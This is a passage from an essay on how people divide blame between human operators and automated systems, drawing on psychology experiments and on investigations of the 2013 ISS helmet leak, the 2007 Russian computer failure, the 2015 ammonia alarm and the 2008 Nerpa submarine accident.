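In a habitat, a controller that vents air while the crew follow the correct procedure resembles the stories with one mistake. An alarm failure that the crew could have caught by checking the gauge resembles the stories where both drivers failed. If these results carry over, outsiders would mostly blame the controller for the vented air and lean towards blaming the crew for the missed alarm. They might lean towards blaming the crew even if the alarm had failed in the same way in another habitat with no one on watch.

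### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system's failure, although that person may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation at the expense of their own.

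A crew member on watch could easily be put in this position, because they are the person at the panel when the vent opens at two o'clock. The engineer who chose the six-hour limit may be on Earth and may have chosen it ten years earlier.

People can blame a human without proof as readily as they blame a machine. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. Awad and colleagues describe how press coverage tended to blame the driver, and how a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Later investigation found no evidence for the rumour.

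Experiments support parts of Elish's idea. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident, and whether she could have taken control in time. They blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than the passengers of ordinary taxis, although neither the occupants nor the taxi passengers had direct control.

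A human who follows an AI's instructions may still get more of the blame. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human and an AI worked together to steal money, with one instructing the other to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the human as more of a cause and more blameworthy than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out.

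Other results limit this idea. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared drivers and soldiers with people who had handed the same tasks to machines. As the humans became less involved in the harm, or less aware of the programming that led to it, participants blamed them less and blamed the manufacturers and company executives more. A taxi passenger is also a very low baseline, since someone can be blamed more than a passenger without receiving most of the blame. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when their job still includes watching the machine and stepping in, as much of the crew's work with life support does.

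### Measuring how much the operator contributed

To say that an operator takes too much of the blame, one needs an estimate of how much they contributed. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, use a model that defines the operator's causal responsibility as

H(X|Y) ÷ H(X).

X is the operator's action and Y is the aid's output. H(X) measures how uncertain an outsider would be about the action, and H(X|Y) measures how uncertain they would be after seeing the aid's output. The result is 0 if the operator always does what the aid indicates, and 1 if the aid's output has no bearing on what the operator does.

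Suppose an alarm comes on half the time, and the operator follows its indication 90% of the time, whether it is on or off. The formula gives 47%. If the operator follows it 99% of the time, the formula gives 8%.

This score measures causal contribution, not fault. An operator who sensibly obeys an excellent aid scores 0, and so does one who blindly obeys a poor aid, even though blind obedience may be what they did wrong.

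Douer and colleagues applied this model in a factory control room and found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. According to *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), this first application covered only simple automation and one type of failure. The control room is still closer to a spacecraft than a road is, because the managers, like ground staff, were judging people who worked with an automated system for them.

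### How capable the machine seems

People might assign different amounts of blame to a scrubber and a talking assistant for the same event. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that managed potato fields. Jarvis used a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version of Jarvis had no concept of pollution or human health. A more capable version had both concepts, could use language and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most capable version also had something like emotions.

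Participants thought the simplest robot was less reckless and less blameworthy than the other two, which they rated about the same. But they thought its action was just as wrong. Whether anybody fell ill made no significant difference to how they rated the robot.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a machine's owner to the machine as the machine becomes more sophisticated. When the robot was more capable, participants thought the farming company was less reckless and its decision to use the robot less wrong. The drop in blame for the company narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so that part of the conclusion is less secure.

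The more recent *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a clearer shift in a story about a legal decision. As the AI's involvement went from low to high, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Part of this shift is to be expected, since the stories gave the AI more of the work.

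*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a study by Kim and Hinds in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even though this behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. If crews react similarly, they might blame an assistant like Daphne-AT for a stuck valve more readily than they would blame a silent controller running the same logic, even though how human a machine seems is no evidence of whether it malfunctioned.

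### Judging one's own failures

A crew member who sent the wrong repair order has a reason to blame the diagnostic aid. Psychologists call the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else self-serving attribution. In a game between humans reported in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), players who shared an outcome with a partner claimed slightly but consistently more credit for successes than blame for failures.

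People may do the same to machines, but this is less certain. The students in Friedman's interviews, which are sometimes cited as evidence that users blame computers, were judging errors they had played no part in. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, say that few studies take the perspective of actual users doing real tasks.

In an experiment, Douer and Meyer put 60 engineering students into 30 pairs. In each pair, the "actor" inspected products for defects by judging the height of a rectangle on a screen, with an alert system that indicated whether each item was defective. The "observer" sat behind the actor and watched. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so nobody could get every answer right. Each actor made 100 decisions with an accurate alert system and 100 with a poor one, which the researchers had set to be exactly as good as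 the actor would be alone.

On a seven-point scale, actors rated their own ability to tell the items apart at 4.3 and the poor system's at about 3.7, which looks like self-protection. The observers' ratings depended on which system they had seen first.

| Who gave the rating | The actor's ability | The poor system, if seen first | The poor system, if seen second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
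| Observers | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Douer and Meyer say that observers who started with the poor system attributed its bad outcomes mainly to the actor, but the difference between their ratings of the system and of the actor wasn't statistically significant. Observers who had already seen the accurate system lowered their ratings of the poor one as much as the actors did. These observers had no failure of their own to excuse, so comparison with a better machine was enough to lower their ratings.

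Actors also rated the accurate system higher than themselves, at between 5.3 and 6.1 compared with 3.9, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to protect their pride. They may have judged the poor system harshly because they knew more about the reasons for their own judgments than for the system's. An actor knows when a rectangle was hard to judge, but sees only a red or green light from the system. The actor may then attribute the system's mistakes to incompetence and their own to bad luck.

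The actors took a larger role than their ratings suggested. According to the model, they should have contributed 12% with the accurate system, but they contributed 49% because they kept overruling the system. Observers underestimated how much more the actors relied on the accurate system than on the poor one. Ground staff watching a crew could make the same mistake and blame a crew member for an error that came from sensibly trusting a good aid.

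In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar tested self-serving attribution more directly. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app, presented as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they randomly told each student that they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players. If people attribute results in ways that protect themselves, the students told they came 68th should attribute more of their result to the app and less to themselves.

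Losing had no significant effect on attribution to the app or to oneself, though the result for oneself came close. Among less sociable students, those who lost attributed less intention to the app than those who won, which is the reverse of scapegoating. The measures were also a poor fit for blame, since students rated whether the app had "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they had felt in control of the game. A student could think the app had sent them the wrong way and still disagree that it had done so deliberately. The experiment also had too few participants to settle the question.

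Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) compared machine and human partners in a game where two players jointly decided how to share money. Having a machine as the partner did not measurably change how responsible or guilty people felt. This counts against the idea that people feel freer to shift responsibility to a machine than to another person, at least when nobody's competence is in question.

Self-protection may still partly explain why the Dutch pilots so often attributed their automation surprises to a malfunction, but they may also have failed to understand what the automation did. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the pilots with equally informed colleagues who had only watched.

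### Judging blame when the cause is known

Participants in almost all of these experiments learn what went wrong. Franklin's stories say that the driver made a mistake, and Awad's say which driver was on a safe course and which one steered off it. Friedman's students were told that there had been a computer error, and Jarvis was described as aware of the risk. Douer and Meyer's actors learned after every decision whether it had been correct. The results therefore show how people assign blame once they know the facts.

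A crew with headaches and a rising carbon dioxide reading doesn't yet know whether the scrubber has failed. Someone could be very fair in dividing blame and still be far too quick to decide that it has. Someone else might blame a faulty scrubber severely but insist on good evidence before calling it faulty. Findings about how much people blame machines therefore don't show how often they accuse a working one.

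Some experiments come closer to testing how people assign blame when they don't know the cause. The treasure hunters knew only their ranking and had to decide what part the app had played, although we can learn little about fault from their answers. Researchers have also found that people given accident reports without the details blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. This suggests that people suspect the machine when details are missing, but with no known cause to check their answers against, nobody can say whether they were wrong.

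In a simulated cabin such as AutoCAMS, researchers could set the true cause of each fault. They could make the carbon dioxide reading rise in the same way each time, with a failed scrubber, a drifting sensor and a crew member's wrong setting each responsible in a third of the trials. Participants would say how likely each explanation was before learning the true cause. If they named the scrubber in 60% of trials, they would be blaming it nearly twice as often as it failed. Half of the participants could run the cabin while the other half only watched. If those at the controls blamed the scrubber more often from the same readings, self-protection would be a much better-supported explanation than it is now.

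## How distrust and fear affect the search for a cause

A crew that sees the carbon dioxide reading climb has to list possible causes, gather evidence, compare accounts and settle on an answer. Distrust of the machine or fear of what is happening can distort that search at any stage, starting with whether anyone notices a problem. Most of the experiments on this took place in laboratories and ordinary workplaces. The main exception is a pair of studies of real space crews, which looked at tension with mission control rather than at machines.

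### Noticing the problem

Distrust can make a crew check its instruments more or less often, depending on what caused the distrust. Rice and Hunt, in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, describe earlier research in which false alarms mainly made operators less willing to act when an alarm sounded, while missed alarms mainly made them less willing to relax when the alarm was silent. Two crews might therefore give an alarm the same low score on a trust questionnaire but behave differently. A crew used to false alarms may respond late to a real one, while a crew whose alarm once failed to sound will probably keep checking the gauge.

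Fear can also hide evidence of bad air, because some of the first evidence is how people feel. A crew member who expects to be taken off their next flight for reporting a headache has a reason to keep quiet about it. An investigator who finds no headaches in the medical log shouldn't assume that nobody had one.

### Why the machine becomes a suspect

Seeing a machine make mistakes can lower people's trust in it more than its record justifies. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one.

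Explaining why the aid might err prevented much of this, but it also increased trust and reliance when they weren't warranted. So if ground staff offer an early, plausible explanation for a strange reading, the crew may stop suspecting a faulty sensor as easily as a working one.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an aid that made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on easy ones too. People who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where it could have helped them, and they performed worse overall. The tasks that are hard for machines often differ from those that are hard for people, so a machine that fails at something simple may still do well at something harder, though it is natural to assume otherwise. A diagnostic program that confuses two crew members' names could still be excellent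 at recognising a stuck valve.

It is less clear how far such distrust spreads. Lee and See describe experiments with simulated process plants in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This suggests that a crew wouldn't necessarily suspect the scrubber after the temperature controller failed. But the operators in those experiments could see that the controllers were separate. A crew that monitors the scrubber, sensors and alarms only through one talking assistant may find it harder to tell them apart.

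The result of an error also affects how people judge the machine. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants did 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial, they answered, saw an aid's recommendation, answered again and rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. This is outcome bias, since the aid had made the same mistake either way. A crew that woke up ill after a bad sensor reading would probably judge the sensor more harshly than a crew that caught the same bad reading in time.

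High stakes may add to the distrust. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of algorithmic recommendations in military decisions that found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion. The AutoCAMS students often accepted bad advice, but no lives were at stake, so a frightened crew might be less compliant. Aversion isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because someone acting on a computer's advice should want better evidence when bystanders could be killed than when sorting photographs.

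Once a crew has listed the machine as a possible cause, they may not notice which other causes they have left out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with several major causes removed. People should have added the probability of the missing causes to the category "all other problems", but they raised that category far too little, and experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. The experiment didn't study distrust, but it suggests that if a crew's first list reads "scrubber bed, scrubber valve, scrubber fan", they won't notice that the sensor and the person on the exercise bike are missing.

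### Suspicion and sabotage

Distrusting a machine is different from being suspicious of it. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, define suspicion towards information technology as the combination of uncertainty, extra thinking (for example, about other explanations for a discrepancy), and a perception that someone may mean harm. In their account, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. By this definition, a crew member who is certain that the scrubber failed isn't suspicious of it, because suspicion requires uncertainty.

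*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that suspicion helps an investigation by making people think of more explanations. 261 students chose routes for a simulated military convoy with advice from an automated system. Training slides warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked the system. In six test trials, it always recommended the best route to some students, always recommended the worst to others, and gave the rest mixed recommendations. The researchers also made the task harder for some students by adding calculations, a 15-second limit or both.

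The students were most suspicious of the system that was always wrong, although the researchers had expected the mixed advice to arouse more suspicion because it was the least predictable.

| What the students reported | Variation explained by the quality of the advice | Variation explained by mental workload |
|---|---|---|
| Overall suspicion | 5% | 3% |
| Perceived intent to harm | 11% | No significant effect |
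| Uncertainty | 4% | No significant effect |
| Thinking about alternative explanations | No significant effect | 3% |

Bad advice made students more inclined to believe that someone was misleading them, but it did not measurably increase how much they considered other explanations. A heavier workload made them consider other explanations less. A busy crew with a badly performing machine could therefore become more convinced of foul play while doing less to test the idea. The effects are small, and the scale for considering other explanations was the least reliable of the four, so it could have missed a real change. The experiment also cannot show how much the warning about hackers mattered, because every student received it.

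In *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000), Bisantz and Seong varied the cause participants were given for a decision aid's failures. Lee and See, who cite the fuller version of the study, report that failures attributed to sabotage affected trust differently from failures attributed to hardware or software. Bisantz and Seong claimed only "some support" for their theory of why trust changes.

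Whether the crew suspects a fault or sabotage affects what counts as evidence. A normal log is some evidence that a valve isn't broken, because a broken valve can't alter the log. But a saboteur might have altered the log too, so someone who suspects sabotage can take a normal log as a sign of the saboteur's skill. No reading will change the crew's minds unless they can say in advance what would.

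Suspicion may also fade. Calhoun and colleagues mention preliminary results from 370 participants whose suspicion rose, levelled off and then fell, as one would expect if suspicion takes effort to sustain. In an investigation that lasts for weeks, people could become less alert before it ends.

### Anger and fear

Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards (1993) compared how anger and sadness affect judgements of cause. Sad participants held circumstances more responsible for an ambiguous event, while angry participants held other people more responsible. Further experiments suggested that the emotion itself produced the difference, because merely thinking about human or situational causes did not.

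The 1993 experiments didn't include machines, and it isn't obvious how their findings apply to a scrubber, which is neither a person nor a circumstance. Anger might turn a crew against the engineer who designed it or whoever last serviced it, drawing attention away from a real mechanical fault. A talking assistant might attract some of the anger that people usually direct at one another.

Later work broadly supports the view that different emotions affect judgement in different ways. Angie and colleagues (2011) pooled published experiments and found moderate to large effects, which varied with the emotions compared. Published experiments tend to overstate effects, however, because null results often go unpublished. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) found that anger aroused by a film carried over into participants' judgements of unrelated negligence cases, but less so when they expected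 to justify those judgements to someone else.

Fear is the more likely emotion in a cabin with bad air, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Keinan (1987) gave students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked in a less orderly way. Tiedens and Linton (2001), by contrast, found that emotions associated with uncertainty, such as worry, led people to process information more carefully than emotions associated with certainty, such as anger, did.

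Perhaps mild worry encourages checking and an immediate threat cuts it short, though neither study tested that. If so, worry might help a crew with hours of good air left to investigate better, while a crew with minutes left would tend to accept the first plausible explanation.

### Tension in isolated crews

The psychiatrist Nick Kanas and his colleagues studied whether space crews redirect their tension towards people outside the crew, which psychologists call displacement. Crew members and mission control staff filled in weekly questionnaires about their mood and their group.

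| Station | Crew members | Mission control staff | Displacement | Decline in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir | 13 | 58 | Evidence for it | None found |
| International Space Station | 17 | 128 | Evidence for it | None found |

These findings are unusually relevant because they come from real crews in closed environments. But the researchers inferred displacement from a correlation. When people reported more tension and low mood, they also felt less supported by their outside supervisors. Poor support could equally cause the tension. If mission control overloaded the schedule for a week, the same pattern would appear even if no one was displacing their feelings.

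No published study appears to have tested whether crews displace tension onto an onboard machine. A machine is a convenient target because blaming it doesn't offend anyone the crew lives with. But unlike mission control, a machine doesn't set their schedule or criticise their work, and believing that it is broken is more frightening than resenting mission control. Researchers could ask a crew each week how well the scrubber was working and compare the answers with its logged performance. If ratings fell in tense weeks while performance stayed the same, displacement would be a reasonable explanation.

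Roderick Kramer, who studied distrust in organisations, offers another reason why isolated people might become suspicious. He argues that people who feel closely watched, unsure of their standing or different from those around them become self-conscious and brood over others' motives. They may then see hostile intent in harmless acts. Space crews are closely watched, so a routine request for a valve setting could sound to them like an accusation, and an assistant that records their conversations could seem to be informing on them. Kramer's account concerns suspicion between people, and applying it to either case is a guess.

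### What witnesses remember and report

A small crew will have talked about a fault long before anyone interviews them. Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people different films of the same event but let each person believe that both had seen the same film. Of those who discussed the event, 71% later reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner. If four crew members all remember a grinding noise from the scrubber, three of them may have picked up that detail from the fourth.

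Discussion can spread suspicion as well as details. Calhoun and colleagues describe a study in which 31 people watched videos of students who might have cheated. Participants were more suspicious after discussing the videos, particularly when the group included a confederate who voiced suspicion. The effects were large, but the sample was very small and the study examined suspicion of people rather than machines.

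Fear of punishment affects what witnesses leave out. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the country introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting in 2001, and 980 in the first year of the new system. The law also made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for staying silent, so protection from punishment doesn't account for the whole increase.

When someone in a sealed cabin hides a mistake, others may blame the machine. Suppose someone left a valve half shut after maintenance, noticed the mistake and opened it without telling anyone. The air recovers, but the log shows an unexplained rise in carbon dioxide, and the scrubber is the only apparent cause. Investigators would need that person's account to rule out the scrubber, and the threat of punishment makes them less likely to get it.

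### What investigators expect to find

Outside investigators have less reason to fear the air, but their expectations can still bias them. MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013) asked undergraduates and professional investigators to investigate a simulated industrial accident. Knowing the safety history of a worker or a piece of equipment biased their judgements, and participants also tended to favour human causes. Teaching them about tunnel vision, the tendency to pursue one explanation and neglect others, reduced the bias.

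Equipment history is relevant, since a valve that has stuck twice is more likely to stick again. But if that history also changes how investigators read the new evidence, they count the history twice. MacLean and Dror (2021) found that contextual information could sway experienced workplace safety inspectors, and that inspectors did not always agree with one another.

Expectations can affect how experts judge even physical evidence. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match years earlier, but said that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their decision. The sample was very small, but these were experts contradicting their own judgements of the same prints. An engineer who receives a valve labelled "failed unit" faces a similar temptation to find a fault, which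 a neutral label would reduce.

### When distrust helps

Distrust can also improve an investigation. Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014) asked people to discover a rule about number sequences. Most people test only sequences that fit their first guess, and so never learn that it is wrong. Distrustful participants were more likely to try sequences that did not fit their guess, and more likely to find the right rule. Similarly, the AutoCAMS students who had seen their aid fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly.

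Participants in the number puzzle also distrusted their own guesses. A crew member who distrusts only the scrubber may test it repeatedly and never question the sensor that made them suspect it. The more useful habit is to ask which reading would show that the scrubber is working, and then take it.

A crew in danger also has good reason to act against a machine before proving that it is at fault. Suppose they put the chance that the scrubber is failing at 5%, switching to a backup takes 60 minutes of work, and ignoring a real failure would be as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. Switching takes 60 minutes but avoids an average loss of 500, so they should switch, although the scrubber is probably fine. They should then log the reason as "possible scrubber fault". If they write "scrubber failed", the next reader will think they confirmed a failure, when they only took a sensible precaution.

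Switching can destroy evidence as well. Lee and See note that people learn little about automation they have stopped using, which makes trust hard to regain. If the crew change the scrubber, the sensor and the fan together and the reading drops, they may never learn which change lowered it. If the air will stay breathable long enough, they can save the readings first and change one thing at a time. If they have only minutes of useful consciousness left, they should put on their masks and accept that the cause may stay unknown.

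## Five investigations aboard spacecraft and a submarine

Real crews and their ground staff have had to act on suspicions before anyone could prove them. In the five cases below, the first suspicion was sometimes wrong and sometimes impossible to confirm or rule out. None of the crews had an AI to diagnose the fault.

A NASA board published a long report on the first case, and journalists quoted or reproduced internal NASA reports on the second and third. Russian authorities do not appear to have published a comparable report on either of the last two. The accounts of those two cases rely on press reports and officials' public statements, so their details are less certain.

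### Water in an astronaut's helmet, 2013

On 16 July 2013, the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano was 44 minutes into a spacewalk outside the ISS when he reported water at the back of his head. An estimated 1 to 1.5 litres entered his helmet. In weightlessness the water clung to him and spread over his eyes, nose and ears. He could have drowned, and he had to feel his way back to the airlock along his safety tether.

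The suit had also leaked a week earlier. After Parmitano's first spacewalk, on 9 July, the crew found between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet. They blamed his drink bag, a pouch inside the suit with a valve that the wearer bites to drink. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the mishap board's report, traces the idea to his spacewalking partner.

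The idea was reasonable. Parmitano's partner had seen no water in the helmet when the two were face to face at the airlock hatch, so the water seemed to have entered while the airlock was refilling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward at the time, and could have squeezed the bag with his chest and opened the valve with his chin. He thought he had seen some water escape, and the bag, which held about a litre, was empty afterwards. Ground staff accepted the explanation, told him to use a new bag, and did not investigate further.

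Other evidence counted against the bag, but nobody asked for some of it. Some of the team heard Parmitano say that he "didn't drink at all", and others that he "didn't drink it all". If he had drunk much of the water, the bag couldn't have supplied a litre. Several team members said later that cold water would have ruled out the bag, but nobody established how warm the water was. The crew had also seen water around the vent port, where oxygen from the suit's life-support backpack enters the helmet. The board found no record of a drink bag releasing more than droplets during a spacewalk, although people widely believed that the bags leaked.

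NASA also had older warnings. In August 2010, a golf-ball-sized blob of water had collected in the helmet of another suit, and a carbon dioxide sensor had failed. NASA's catalogue of possible suit failures listed eight ways water from the backpack could get into the ventilation loop. One entry listed up to 10 pounds of water, or about 4.5 litres, but gave the consequence as a fogged helmet. Engineers expected that much water to stall the fan, as it had in tests on Earth.

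The second spacewalk gave the team several more chances to doubt the bag.

| Minutes into the spacewalk | Event |
|---|---|
| 38 | The suit's carbon dioxide sensor goes off scale |
| 44 | Parmitano reports water and says he doesn't think it is from his bag |
| 47 | A controller suggests to a colleague that it may be coming from the vent port |
| 49 | Parmitano, asked about the source, says his only guess is the bag |
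| 54 | He says that the leak is not from the bag and is increasing |
| 57 | The flight director discusses the bag, now empty, as the likely source |
| About 67 | Ground staff end the spacewalk |

Someone on the ground had therefore suggested the right source three minutes after the first report. But the voice channels were crowded, and the board concluded that many people had missed or misunderstood what Parmitano said. The mistake mattered because the backpack held more than four litres, while the bag could leak a litre at most, and Parmitano had by then drunk what was left in it.

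The carbon dioxide sensor's failure was also evidence of water in the ventilation loop. Moisture had made this type of sensor fail before, but usually near the end of a long spacewalk. Controllers were right not to believe the false reading, but they were so used to these failures that they had a standard procedure for carrying on without the sensor, and they gave little thought to how early it had failed this time. NASA's board thought a more reliable sensor might have warned them sooner.

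The water came from the backpack. Contamination had blocked holes in the drum of the water separator, which removes moisture from the circulating oxygen, and water had spilled into the ventilation loop. The leak stopped when the crew replaced the unit containing the separator. When the board reported in December 2013, investigators still didn't know where the contamination had come from.

The board called the first leak a misdiagnosed suit failure and concluded that the second spacewalk would not have gone ahead if the team had investigated the leak thoroughly. NASA's *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* also records that the team accepted another explanation and stopped looking. In doing so, the team ruled out the life-support equipment without proof, although nobody had declared the backpack sound.

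It is less certain that a week would have been long enough to find the blocked separator, since the crew replaced two other parts before they reached it. But they could have tested the bag quickly. The day after the second spacewalk, they filled it, pressed on it and found no leak. The same result on 9 July would have left the team with no explanation for the large amount of water.

Recordings and interviews show why people didn't look further. Some water in the helmet had come to seem normal. Team members expected managers to refuse requests for crew time that wasn't for science, and thought a formal investigation would use up the week they needed to prepare for the next spacewalk. The board documented too much confidence in the suit and distrust of the sensor, though it didn't use the word "over-reliance".

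The board did not document fear of the leak affecting anyone's judgement. It praised Parmitano's calm and recorded that he hadn't wanted to end a spacewalk over something trivial. It thought the flight control team had performed well, given what the team knew. That assessment seems fairer for the 23 minutes between Parmitano's report and the decision to end the spacewalk than for the week before, when people had time to ask how cold the water had been.

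The same haste affected the work that followed. Ground staff had the crew dry the suit with a vacuum cleaner, without first testing the procedure on a working suit. The suction partly opened the regulator on the backup oxygen tank, whose pressure fell by nearly 500 pounds per square inch. This brought pure oxygen into contact with an electrical appliance and could have started a fire. Interviewees said they felt pressure to do the job in the next free slot in the crew's schedule.

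### The Russian computers, 2007

On 13 June 2007, three computers that controlled the Russian segment of the ISS lost power. The atmosphere control system stopped, and the thrusters that held the station steady no longer fired automatically. Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007) reports that the crew's air and water were in no immediate danger, and that the station relied partly on the thrusters of the docked space shuttle Atlantis.

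Russian officials first suspected American equipment. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), they blamed "dirty" power from a newly installed solar wing. They also suggested that the station, which the shuttle crew had just enlarged, might be building up an electric charge as it moved through the Earth's magnetic field. James Oberg, who wrote the article, had worked in NASA mission control for 22 years. He quotes internal NASA reports but adds his own opinions, and he harshly criticizes the Russian engineers.

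The main evidence at the time was a coincidence in timing, as the computers failed three days after Atlantis arrived on 10 June. Checking new power equipment is sensible when computers lose power, and Russian officials were not the only ones who thought so. NASA reported round-the-clock work on 14 and 15 June that focused on the computers' power sources and included checks for variations in voltage.

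The crew then used jumper cables to bypass a power-monitoring device on two of the three computers, on the theory that electrical interference was producing false commands inside it. By the time Atlantis left on 19 June, the computers seemed to be working normally, though nobody yet knew why the repair had worked. Anyone who suspected the solar wing could have taken the recovery as confirmation, because the bypass would also have stopped the device from reacting to bad power.

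Over the following weeks, the cosmonauts Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov took the equipment apart. Electronic probes had failed to find the fault, but the two men found connector pins that were wet and corroded. One wire had short-circuited in a "power off" line that ran to all three computers and was meant to protect them from power surges. A single patch of corrosion had shut down three computers that were supposed to back one another up. The jumper cables had worked because they kept the false command from reaching the computers.

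According to the internal report, the moisture "presumably" came from a nearby dehumidifier. Oberg explains that the dehumidifier had been malfunctioning and released surges of water vapour as it repeatedly switched on and off. Cold air from the same machine sometimes chilled the cables enough for the vapour to condense on them. When the crew removed an old unit in August, they found cold droplets and mould behind it. They installed replacement computers, removed the jumper cables and checked that the system still worked.

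American power equipment was wrongly blamed in this case. The machine that had failed was a piece of life-support equipment on the Russian side, and a design flaw in the computers' protection made the effects severe.

The accusation is well documented, but the role of distrust is an inference. IEEE Spectrum says the Russians' first instinct was to blame their partners, though the timing alone could have caused the same suspicion. The article also says that a series of bad guesses by senior Russian managers distracted the engineers, which would be harmful whatever the motive. Over-reliance is an inference too. The designers had evidently counted on having three computers, but the article doesn't show that the crew neglected any check that would have revealed the corrosion, or that fear had any effect.

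### The ammonia alarm, 2015

Inside the American segment of the ISS, water carries heat from the equipment to ammonia that circulates outside. Ammonia is poisonous, so a breach between the two systems could be deadly. On 14 January 2015, an alarm indicated that ammonia might be leaking into a module called Node 2. The six crew members put on masks, moved to the Russian segment and sealed it off from the American one. According to *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015), they took shelter there twice.

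NASA gave two different times for the alarm. The agency's daily report, reproduced in Boucher's *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015* (2015), gives 3:58 a.m. US Central time. A NASA statement that morning, reproduced in SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015), gives about 4 a.m. Eastern time, roughly an hour earlier.

The monitoring system indicated a leak because pressure had risen in one of the station's water loops, which can happen when ammonia leaks into the water. NASA spokesman Rob Navias told SpaceNews the same day that a faulty sensor or data relay box could also explain the reading, and that no data so far suggested a real leak. He described the evacuation as a precaution. Controllers also shut down one of the outside ammonia loops and equipment in several modules.

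CBS News' *U.S. part of space station evacuated* reports that a few hours later, engineers who studied the data had found no sign of an ammonia leak and suspected a circuit board in a relay computer. The station's programme manager, Michael Suffredini, also thought a card in one of these computers had probably failed.

Ground staff eventually traced the alarm to an erroneous signal from one of Node 2's relay computers. After they restarted the computer, the readings returned to normal. At about 2:06 p.m. Central time, ten or eleven hours after the alarm, the crew put on masks, went back into the American segment, tested the air and detected no ammonia. The successful restart is consistent with a fault in the relay computer but doesn't show which part failed. The air test was separate evidence that no coolant had leaked, because it didn't depend on the computer that had raised the alarm.

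The cooling system was under suspicion for several hours, but nobody wrongly blamed it. NASA called the leak possible, named other explanations on the first day and acted as though the worst one might be true. Losing the day's planned work was much less serious than breathing ammonia would have been.

The evacuation wasn't over-reliance, because nobody had time to check for ammonia safely before leaving. It could still be called a commission error, since the alarm prompted an action that turned out to be unnecessary. The published accounts don't document any effect of fear or distrust. Former station commander Chris Hadfield wrote that he had lost count of how often crews practised this procedure, so training is enough to explain how quickly the crew responded.

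### Gas aboard the submarine Nerpa, 2008

On 8 November 2008, the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa was on sea trials in the Sea of Japan when its fire-suppression system released gas into occupied compartments, although there was no fire. The submarine was carrying 208 people, far more than its normal crew. Twenty people died, most of them civilians aboard for the trials.

Within days, investigators announced that a sailor had set off the system without permission and had confessed. They traced the events to a person and implied that the equipment was not at fault. The confession was the main public evidence for the accusation.

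Submariners and engineers quoted in the press doubted that one sailor could easily have released the gas by mistake. Some suspected a fault in the new control system, which was still being tested, as was the rest of the vessel. The sailor reportedly later withdrew his confession and said investigators had pressured him. Analysis of the gas reportedly found a large proportion of tetrachloroethylene, a toxic solvent, instead of a standard fire suppressant.

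Prosecutors charged both the sailor and the submarine's commander. A jury in a military court acquitted them in September 2011. Russia's Supreme Court overturned the acquittals in 2012 and ordered a new trial. A second jury reportedly acquitted both men in 2013.

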